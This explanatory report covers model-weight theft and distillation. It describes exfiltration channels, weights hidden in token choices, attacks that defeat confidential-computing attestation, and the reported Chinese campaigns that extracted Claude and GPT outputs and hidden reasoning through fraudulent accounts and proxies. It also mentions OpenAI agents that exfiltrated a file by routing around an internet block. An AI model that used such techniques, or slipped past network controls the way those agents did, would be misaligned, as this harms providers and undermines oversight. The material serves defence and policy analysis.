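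A strict limit gives the provider weeks or months to notice the theft. A thief can shorten that time by storing each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 would cut it from 93 days to 23, although the stolen model might perform slightly worse.

The same limit gives smaller secrets little protection. At 1 megabit per second, the 731-megabyte file that OpenAI's agents took would take only 97 minutes to send, and Ding's documents would probably take less. The limit also fails if data can leave by another route. OpenAI had blocked its agents from using the internet directly, so they sent their requests through an internal server that supplied software packages.

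Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. OpenAI announced several changes after the July 2026 incident. It now restricts research clusters to approved destinations, enforces the restrictions at more than one point in the network, and watches for unusually large transfers. It also runs high-risk code in separate virtual machines.

### Weights hidden in ordinary replies

A service cannot block all outgoing data, because it has to send customers their answers. A service that writes a million tokens per second, averaging four bytes each, sends 32 megabits per second, enough to carry a terabyte in about three days. Customers would soon notice if a thief sent raw weights instead of answers, but a thief who controlled the server could hide the weights inside normal text.

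The thief can hide stolen data in the random choice of each token. If "large" and "big" are both likely next words, the thief can choose "large" to stand for 0 and "big" for 1. An accomplice who poses as a customer collects the replies and decodes them. At one hidden bit per token, the service in this example would leak a terabyte in 93 days if every reply went to an accomplice.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the random choices a server makes when it generates tokens. The server has to draw its random numbers from a known starting value, called a seed. A separate, trusted computer reruns some of the prompts with the same seed and looks for tokens that the model should not have chosen. The check allows for occasional mismatches, because small rounding differences can lead even uncompromised computers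 to choose different tokens when two are nearly tied.

On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, this check reduced the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of what was possible before, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The theft would take more than 200 times as long, about 51 years instead of 93 days. The provider has to pay for the extra computing, and the check works only if the thief doesn't also control the computer that runs it.

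### Confidential computing and remote attestation

The defences described so far rely on whoever runs the servers being honest. A developer may not want to trust the cloud company that hosts its weights, and a customer may not want to trust the provider with its prompts. Confidential computing is meant to protect both.

The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that it keeps from the hypervisor, the software that divides a server between customers. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia extends the protection to GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the protection covers prompts, answers and weights while the model is running, including when they travel between the processor and the GPUs.

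The customer still needs to know that the remote machine is really protected. Remote attestation provides this evidence:

1. The customer calculates a measurement of the software that should be running. This is a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. As the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates the same kind of measurement from the software it actually loads.
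3. The customer sends a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The virtual machine creates an encryption key and asks the processor for a report that contains the measurement, the random number and the public half of the key.
4. The processor signs the report with a secret key. Certificates from the manufacturer show that this secret key belongs to a genuine chip. The GPU provides a signed report of its own.
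5. The customer checks the signatures, the measurement and the versions of the chip's own software. If they are acceptable, the customer encrypts the prompt so that only that virtual machine can read it. A developer can send the key to its encrypted weights in the same way.

A matching attestation measurement proves only that the expected software is running. If that software logs every prompt, users will not learn this from attestation unless someone has inspected the code. Confidential computing also does not hide the size and timing of replies, or stop a customer from training a student model on the replies.

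Attestation doesn't yet cover everything in a large GPU server. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that customers of Nvidia's Blackwell systems can verify the processor and the GPUs' protected mode, but not the software that manages the connections between GPUs or how it routes the data.

Remote attestation also does not prove where the machine is. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could redirect a connection meant for a genuine server to a compromised one. They tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none stopped the attack. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp among the affected services.

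### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation depends on the processor keeping its signing key secret. In October 2025, researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that extracted this key from Intel processors with the latest security updates. They built a device for under $1,000 and placed it between the processor and its memory (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026).

The device captured only encrypted data, but these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so the attackers could recognise repeated values without decrypting them. They watched the processor sign one report, matched the encrypted values it read to the steps of the calculation, and worked out the signing key. With the key, they could sign false reports for a computer that had no protection. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia report as their own and ran AI workloads outside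 the protected environment while appearing to meet Nvidia's checks.

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that its technology is not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD takes the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announces no fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel said it could not change the memory encryption on existing chips through a software update.

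A newer attack is cheaper and easier to carry out. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a device with $159 of parts that takes minutes to install. The device makes the memory ignore selected writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. Encryption does not reveal this because the old data still decrypts correctly. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, lists replaying old memory among the threats the technology stops. *DDRop* shows that this protection does not extend to an attacker who can tamper with the hardware.

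On Intel's TDX, the researchers replaced the measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a trusted one, and the processor signed the false report. They could also switch a victim's virtual machine into debugging mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and read its memory. A stricter Intel setting stops the debugging attack but not the forged report. The attackers need brief physical access once to install the device, and after that they need only software, including control of the hypervisor. A technician could install the device, or someone could do so before the server reached the data centre.

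Other attacks need no physical access:

- **A stolen root secret.** *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the secret from which one generation of AMD server processors derives its signing keys. Anyone who has this secret could make an outdated machine appear fully updated.
- **Misdirected memory.** *Mior* (2026) redirected the AMD security processor's reads and writes while the server was starting, which left important memory protections switched off. The hypervisor could then read protected virtual machines or forge their reports.
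- **Data left in the processor.** *SKYFALL* recovered data from protected virtual machines through traces in the processor's own cache.

AMD treats these software attacks differently from physical ones. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AMD lists fixes for *Mior* and *SKYFALL* dated 12 August 2026. AMD planned to send the full firmware updates to server makers in November for *SKYFALL* and in December for *Mior*, and customers then have to get them from the server makers. *Mior* requires control of both the hypervisor and the server's startup software. A dishonest cloud operator would have both, but a fellow tenant would normally have neither. AMD issued patches for StackWarp, another attack on its protected virtual machines, in July 2025, six months before researchers published it. SecurityWeek reports that AMD rated that flaw low severity.

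Confidential computing therefore still makes theft harder for other tenants, remote intruders and employees without physical access to the servers, but it gives much less protection against a cloud operator willing to tamper with them. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept only processors known to be in secure data centres, though customers would then have to trust whoever guards those centres. Some services have begun to check that processors are in such centres.

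## The campaigns reported against commercial language models, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government accuse Chinese companies of distilling American language models on a large scale without permission, in campaigns that had begun by late 2024. Google has reported a similar attack on its Gemini models. Most of what outsiders know comes from the accusers, who have published counts and descriptions but little of the evidence behind them.

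### The first disclosures

OpenAI has suspected DeepSeek since January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. OpenAI then opened an investigation with Microsoft, according to TechInformed. On 12 February 2026, it sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had developed new ways to avoid detection and was using third-party services to hide where its accounts came from. It also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models, Just Security reports.

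The same month, Google's Threat Intelligence Group disclosed that it had disrupted attempts that used more than 100,000 prompts to extract Gemini's reasoning. The group added that such attacks do not usually put ordinary users at risk (The Hacker News, 2026).

On 23 February, Anthropic published figures for three companies. It counted over 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the total. Together, the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging roughly 690 exchanges each. At that rate, many of the accounts could have passed as a busy programmer's.

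In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators about a larger campaign, alleging that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

### Adding up the September figures

Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them. The table shows these counts alongside the February figures.

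| Company | February disclosure | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
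| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count | |
| Sum | About 16.6 million | About 190 million | |

Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the 190 million. Its count overlaps with the 29 million in the June letter, so adding the two would double-count the overlap.

The two Alibaba counts are also hard to reconcile. Anthropic reports that the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so at most about 93 million of the 151 million exchanges could have taken place in July. At least 58 million must date from May and June, which is twice what the letter reported for April to June. The letter's count may have stopped early in June, or Anthropic may have traced more accounts to Alibaba afterwards.

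Not all of the 190 million exchanges were training examples. Zhipu used most of its traffic to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own research software. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of Claude's answers to their customers. Anthropic reports that both companies also collected exchanges of this kind for training, but does not say what share. However, the total includes only the exchanges Anthropic detected, and for DeepSeek it covers only two weeks of those.

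### How the requests got through

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so Chinese laboratories that want Claude's answers have to use intermediaries, usually proxy services known as "transfer stations". Their operators open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, or use API keys stolen from legitimate customers, then forward their own customers' requests to Claude. They charge a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

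SecureWorld's account of the US agencies' findings describes several other routes to the models. Cloud companies and aggregators resell access. Aggregators offer many companies' models through one interface and may remove the details that identify a user. Some laboratories buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. StepFun allegedly pooled its employees' accounts and spread the work among them.

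Blocking one route achieves little if the laboratory's software automatically switches to another. Just Security reports that new accounts appeared within hours to replace those Anthropic had banned. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic found that some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, presumably because all three had bought access from the same proxies.

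A laboratory can also obtain a model's answers without sending any requests. Transfer stations often save their users' conversations without telling them, and some sell the transcripts. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought such conversations from data vendors. MiniMax allegedly set up a proxy service through a shell company. Because the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's, Anthropic concludes that MiniMax set it up to collect conversations for training. That is plausible, although the service could also have been meant to make money.

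The September report alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly sent their own customers' requests to Claude. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Its customers believed that Moonshot's Kimi model was answering them. DeepSeek identified customers using certain coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and relayed requests from some of them. Xiaomi allegedly answered its customers with its own model, saved the conversations and replayed them to Claude later.

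Each of these arrangements would give a company realistic questions along with Claude's answers, and would also expose the customers. Anthropic reports that the relayed requests contained a surveillance archive from someone probably connected to the Chinese military, and working passwords for a Russian government database. The Xiaomi sessions included the names and contact details of hundreds of people. Google's reassurance to ordinary users therefore does not extend to customers of a company that relays their prompts to a rival.

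### What the companies were after

The campaigns concentrated on coding, reasoning and agentic work, in which a model carries out a task in many steps with software tools. Anthropic regards these abilities as Claude's most distinctive. Moonshot also sought help with image recognition and agents that operate a computer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

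In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, for use in reinforcement learning. In others, it asked for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

By the summer, reasoning traces had become the main target. Anthropic and OpenAI hide or summarise these traces, so the companies behind the campaigns looked for ways to make the models write them out in full. One laboratory, which Anthropic does not name, tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, and the laboratory built a larger campaign on those that worked. Alibaba allegedly used traces from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to train three generations of its Qwen models.

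Anthropic reports that Zhipu wanted help with hacking skills before it released its GLM-5.3 model. Zhipu's researchers turned public records of software flaws into practice challenges and tried to collect solutions from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. They gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, then mainly used another American company's best model and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade its answers. Anthropic attributes the switch to weaker safeguards on those two models. Anthropic is the only source for this account, which reflects well on Fable.

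### Testing the US agencies' advisory

In an April memo quoted by Lawfare, the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), lists the models each company used and the skills it sought.

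The lists contain mistakes. The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, dates V3 to December 2024 and R1 to January 2025. Most of the American models did not exist then:

| Model | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| **DeepSeek V3** | **December 2024** |
| **DeepSeek R1** | **January 2025** |
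| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

Eight of the 12 models came out after R1. The table leaves out the advisory's "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" because OpenAI released no models under exactly those names. DeepSeek published updated versions of V3 and R1 later in 2025, and these could have drawn on some of the newer models. But the period in the advisory ends in mid-2025, before Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, so either the period or the list is wrong. Perhaps the agencies listed every model that DeepSeek had queried over a longer time and attached the list to its two most famous products.

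The same problem weakens the advisory's criticism that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million leaves out distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, which could have learned from only a few of the listed models.

Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 as an open-weight model. Anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, so using its answers doesn't require false accounts or getting around access restrictions. The list also includes Google's image model twice, once as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and once under its nickname, Nano Banana. The agencies name Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2, but M2 came out in October 2025, about three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro. A later version of M2 could have used it.

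The most serious claim about Moonshot is that it used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, released in July 2026. US officials accused Moonshot of distillation when K3 appeared. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected that they had seen no evidence for the accusation, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. Anthropic's September report does little to support the claim about Fable. Anthropic wrote that only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos models. It attributes the attempt on Fable that it describes to Zhipu, and its account of Moonshot mentions Opus.

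The agencies also describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This inference is weak because the number of requests does not measure how much of a model's ability came from the answers. The original V3 trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens, while the agencies attribute billions to all six companies together. A small amount of well-chosen text can still greatly affect the later stages of training, so distillation may have been important to these companies without being the core of their strategy.

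These errors do not show that the companies are innocent. DeepSeek may well have queried all 12 models, even if most of the answers came too late for R1. But the advisory adds less to the American developers' own accounts than the involvement of three agencies might suggest. SecureWorld's summary includes details that Anthropic had published in February, such as MiniMax's switch within 24 hours. The agencies must also have had other sources, because their lists cover models from four American developers, but they do not identify them. SecureWorld notes that the agencies present the Chinese government's awareness of the campaigns as an inference, without direct evidence.

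### OpenAI's case against Moonshot

On 30 September, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort to extract the reasoning that its models hide from users. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning as readable text, without breaking the encryption that protects it.

The activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests fitting the pattern from more than 4,000 users. By 28 July, when it stopped the operation, it had identified a wider group of 15,000 suspicious users, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). These numbers are much smaller than Anthropic's, though each successful request would have produced a reasoning trace that OpenAI does not sell.

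OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on Moonshot's behalf, and does not know whether the rest is connected. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. OpenAI declined to share more "for security reasons". Outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August. Their report is good independent evidence that the method worked, but it does not help identify who used it in July. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

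### What the attributions rest on

Anthropic has explained its reasoning more fully than OpenAI. In February, it cited network addresses, information attached to requests, and reports from unnamed partners that had seen the same activity on their own services. The evidence differed between companies:

- **DeepSeek.** Groups of accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Anthropic traced them to particular researchers at the company.
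- **Moonshot.** Information in the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- **MiniMax.** The requests' timing fitted the company's published product plans.

Shared payments and coordinated timing show that one operator controls a set of accounts, but that operator could be a reseller with many customers. Timing is the weaker evidence, because many ordinary customers also move to a new model on the day it comes out. Links to named employees are much better evidence, but they would not show what the employees were doing, since Chinese programmers also use Claude for everyday work. The agencies themselves report that MiniMax used Claude Code to write internal software.

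The conversations that Anthropic described in September could be stronger evidence than any of this. If thousands of requests contained Kimi customers' live sessions, and those customers then received Claude's answers, it would be hard to explain how anyone but Moonshot was responsible. The case against Xiaomi is less clear. Many of the replayed sessions had passed through independent routing services, and Anthropic reports that some such services save and sell conversations, so an outsider cannot rule out that someone other than Xiaomi replayed them.

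Showing that a company sent requests does not prove that it trained a model on the answers. Anthropic may have had unusual insight into the training, because some of the companies used Claude to build their training systems. SenseTime, for example, allegedly had Claude write its distillation software and monitor its training runs.

Anthropic has not published the account lists, payment records or matching requests that would let others check its conclusions, so readers have to take its "high confidence" largely on trust. For other operations in the same September report, including a network of fake dating apps, it lists web domains and a network address that investigators can look up, but it gives no such list for any of the distillation campaigns. There are good reasons to withhold such details, which would help the operators avoid detection and could expose customers' data.

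### The replies, and who gains

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the September advisory and accused the United States of trying to monopolise computing power and of a double standard, because American companies use distillation too. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

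When the same newspaper covered Anthropic's June letter, Alibaba had not answered its request for comment. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry. Tian called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind the leading American companies. Even if that were the motive, the allegations about stolen payment cards and relayed customer data would remain unanswered.

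Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in their accusations, because they compete with the companies they accuse, several of which give away models that do similar work. Anthropic also used its February disclosure to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. It claimed that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends significantly on American models, and so is not evidence that the limits have failed. The advisory cites two White House policy documents, and SecureWorld treats it as part of a wider government campaign. These commercial and policy interests could encourage exaggeration, but Anthropic also had a reason to keep quiet, because by its own account a company it bars from using Claude did so more than 151 million times in three months.

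## When stealing a model pays

If the accusations are right, several companies decided that copying American models was worth the money and the risk. Whether a thief gains from copying a model depends on what the copy is worth, what it costs, and what else the thief could have done. The net gain is

$$G=V-(Q+T+E+pL)$$

Here $V$ is the copy's value to the thief, $Q$ is the cost of the queries, $T$ is the cost of training the student model, and $E$ is the cost of evading the provider's controls. The last term is the expected penalty, the chance $p$ of a penalty multiplied by its size $L$.

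A positive $G$ is not enough, because the thief could instead build a model worth $V_b$ at a cost of $B$, or adapt a free open model at a cost of $A$ to get something worth $V_o$. Theft pays only if

$$G>\max(V_b-B,\ V_o-A,\ 0)$$

Suppose a stolen copy would be worth $10 million and cost $3 million in all, a gain of $7 million. If the thief could instead adapt an open model for $1 million and end up with something worth $9 million, the gain would be $8 million, making the lawful choice better by $1 million.

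The argument that theft pays has four premises:

1. Copying a model costs less than building one.
2. The copy is worth having.
3. Somebody is in a position to gain from it.
4. The penalties are small.

### The price of the answers

In February 2026, Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It did not publish their length or what the companies paid. If each answer was 2,000 tokens long and cost $15 per million tokens, the bill was

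$$16{,}000{,}000\times 2{,}000\times\frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000}=\$480{,}000$$

The token count and the price are assumptions, and the token count may be far too low. Nathan Lambert suggests 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, because programming agents handle a lot of text. The table applies both estimates to the February count and to the 190 million exchanges in Anthropic's September report.

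| Exchanges | Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Cost at $15 per million | Cost at a tenth of that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 2,000 | 32 billion | $480,000 | $48,000 |
| 16 million | 10,000 | 160 billion | $2.4 million | $240,000 |
| 16 million | 25,000 | 400 billion | $6 million | $600,000 |
| 190 million | 2,000 | 380 billion | $5.7 million | $570,000 |
| 190 million | 25,000 | 4.75 trillion | $71 million | $7.1 million |

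The figures for long exchanges are probably too high, because many of those tokens would be input, which providers charge less for.

The last column reflects the prices of Chinese resellers. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, found access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price. But cheap answers may come from a different model than the one advertised. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers by Germany's CISPA research centre, in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for the real one. A laboratory that trained on such answers without checking them would be using output from a weaker model than it had paid for.

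Flat-rate subscriptions can lower the cost of stealing a model. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Chinese companies saved money by sharing premium subscriptions, but do not estimate how much. A $200 monthly plan is cheaper than paying $15 per million tokens if it produces more than 13.3 million tokens a month, or about 6,700 answers of 2,000 tokens each.

The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 690 exchanges each. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, each account's answers would be worth $21, so a $200 plan would have cost nearly ten times as much as the answers were worth. At 25,000 tokens, they would be worth $259, more than the price of the plan. Spreading requests over thousands of accounts makes them harder to notice, but it also leaves much of each subscription unused.

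Evading identity checks can cost more than buying the model's answers. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for an identity document and a live selfie. Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to pass such checks for others. Qian does not give a price for a verified Claude account, but reports that iris scans for Worldcoin, another service, sold for under $30. At $30 each, 24,000 verified accounts would cost $720,000, which is 50% more than the answers cost in the first estimate. The real cost is probably lower, since Anthropic checks only some users.

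### What the answers replace

RAND estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, each more than the largest bill in the table. Both models date from 2023, and leading developers now spend far more. But a company that has bought a set of answers still needs a base model, chips, engineers and many experiments to turn it into a model.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI developers spend most of their computing on experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu, which Anthropic accuses of distillation, spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

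Epoch AI estimates that distillation can reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It acknowledges that the evidence is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller Qwen models, the saving was several-fold on a science test and far larger on a mathematics test. The open model Olmo 3 beat similar models after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its method, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and distillation would probably not close that gap.

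The clearest saving is on training examples. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra points out that Western laboratories pay experts, through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each to distil R1. That much text would cost $60,000 at $15 per million tokens, while the same number of examples from experts would cost $20 million at $25 each.

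Copying a model is much cheaper than building one for a company that already has most of what it needs to train it. A company starting from nothing must pay for everything else as well, so the price of the target model's answers hardly affects its total cost.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's $5.6 million

Much of the argument about cheap Chinese models concerns one number. According to DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, this comes to $5.576 million:

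| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |

DeepSeek stated that the total excluded its earlier research and its experiments on the model's design and data, so it is not an estimate of what V3 cost to develop, although people have often quoted it as one.

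According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), some critics doubt even the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training V3, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed no better. The paper attributes part of the difference to V3's more efficient design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. An independent calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) also supports DeepSeek's figure. It predicts about 2.5 million hours from the model's size and the amount of training text.

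The US agencies object that the published figure of $5.6 million excludes the true cost of data DeepSeek obtained by distillation. The objection is fair, but the omitted cost is probably small. The agencies attribute "billions of tokens" to all six accused companies together. If DeepSeek had bought 10 billion of these tokens at $15 per million, it would have paid $150,000, less than 3% of the published figure. Producing equally good data without an American model might have cost far more, but nobody has published an estimate.

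The larger costs left out of DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure are salaries, failed experiments and chip purchases. The figure is a believable price for one training run but a poor guide to the cost of building a rival model, whether or not DeepSeek distilled another model.

### When the thief already has the data

Stealing a model may not be worthwhile even when copying it costs little. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers exaggerate the threat from model extraction because they overlook the data an attacker must already have. An attack on a classifier works best with inputs like those used to train the target. An attacker who has such inputs has already done much of the work of building a classifier and gains only the labels.

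Shafran and colleagues compare the two sides' costs. An owner labels $n$ examples, each with a labelling cost $p_l$ and a collection cost $c$. The attacker's figures have the subscript $a$, and the attack saves money only if

$$n_a(p_{l,a}+c_a)<n(p_l+c)$$

They apply this to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. The photographs are free to collect, and workers hired through Amazon would label them all for $2,400, or four cents each. Truong and colleagues' attack needs no photographs but takes 20 million queries, so it saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. Orekondy and colleagues quoted $1–2 per thousand queries for image services, which is 8 to 17 times that price.

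An attacker with 3,000 suitable photographs could pay up to $0.80 per query without spending more than the owner. This comparison makes the attack look better than it is, because the copy would be poor. When Shafran and colleagues gave the attacker a tenth of the training photographs, the copy reached 79.2% accuracy, compared with the target's 95.5%. With half of them, it reached 92.1%.

They also trained the student on the correct labels instead of the target's answers. It learned just as fast and did almost as well as a student trained on the target's answers, even when those answers were full probabilities. The probabilities helped only when the attacker had few suitable photographs. Similarly, adding unrelated images improved the results by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training data, but by at most 1.4% for one with half of it.

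Queries may still be the cheapest source of labels. Labelling half the CIFAR-10 training photographs would cost about $1,000 by hand and $25–50 by query at Orekondy and colleagues' prices. But few companies would risk a lawsuit to save less than $1,000. Models that label medical images are a better target, as Shafran and colleagues acknowledge, because only a specialist can label those images by hand.

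The objection is weaker for language models, whose "labels" are long solutions, programs and explanations that cost much more to produce than the questions. A company with a million good programming problems but no solutions lacks the more expensive part of a training set. Good problems are still necessary, which may be why customers' relayed requests and resellers' saved conversations are valuable.

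### How far Chinese laboratories depend on copying

In their September advisory, the US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' development and say it has significantly shortened development times and reduced costs. The White House was more cautious in its April memo. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the White House said distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

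Millidge thinks the effect of distillation "has been oversold". Distilled examples mostly prepare a model for reinforcement learning, the later stage that produces the largest gains. In that stage the model has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's answers cannot replace those attempts.

Preparation before reinforcement learning matters because there is nothing to reinforce if the model never solves a problem. Millidge replies that developers can start in other ways, such as sampling many attempts and training on the correct ones. DeepSeek showed in 2025 that reinforcement learning could produce reasoning without prepared examples, although the result was less efficient and somewhat erratic. Building varied practice tasks and checking answers reliably are harder problems, and distillation does little to solve either. Millidge has a stake in this debate because Zyphra also distils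 from other companies' models.

Lambert gives distillation more credit, arguing that the 150–400 billion tokens Moonshot and MiniMax may have collected by February could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for one of those stages. Lambert still doubts that distillation was crucial, partly because answers from a good teacher model can unexpectedly make a student model worse, and finding out which answers help is a research problem.

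In February, Lambert reasonably called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude negligible, but Anthropic's September count for the company is about 80 times as high. DeepSeek's use of Claude no longer looks like a small team's experiment, though the point about reinforcement learning still holds.

A writer for the newsletter Interconnected, who visited most of China's leading laboratories in 2026, offers a different explanation. China has no well-developed industry selling expert-written training data, and one team found the local vendors' work poor. Independent laboratories therefore copy out of need, while those inside large technology companies can use data from the parent company's other businesses. On this view, cutting off access would set some companies back only temporarily, since a data industry is not hard to build. The distinction between the two kinds of laboratory now looks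 weak, because Anthropic accused two large technology companies, Alibaba and Xiaomi, in its September report, and Alibaba had by far the largest count.

SCSP, an American policy organisation that wants tougher action against distillation, accepts that benchmark scores cannot separate Chinese engineering from copying. Its report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) tracks an index that combines more than 50 tests. The gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The US agencies date the start of the campaigns they describe to late 2024, and most of the narrowing came before or near then. The known campaigns therefore cannot explain most of the narrowing, though earlier copying could have gone unnoticed.

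A real cut in access would be a better test, although its effect may be hard to separate from that of other changes. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors, and attributes this to chip controls and problems with Chinese chips as well as to the crackdown on distillation.

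Current evidence suggests that distillation saves these companies time and money, especially when they enter a new field. Calling it a "critical core" overstates its importance, because they would probably have competitive models without it, though later and at greater expense.

### Competing, selling and saving on fees

A thief can gain by using the copy to compete with the model's owner, selling it to a competitor, avoiding query fees, or reselling access to the original. A theft that is worthwhile for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

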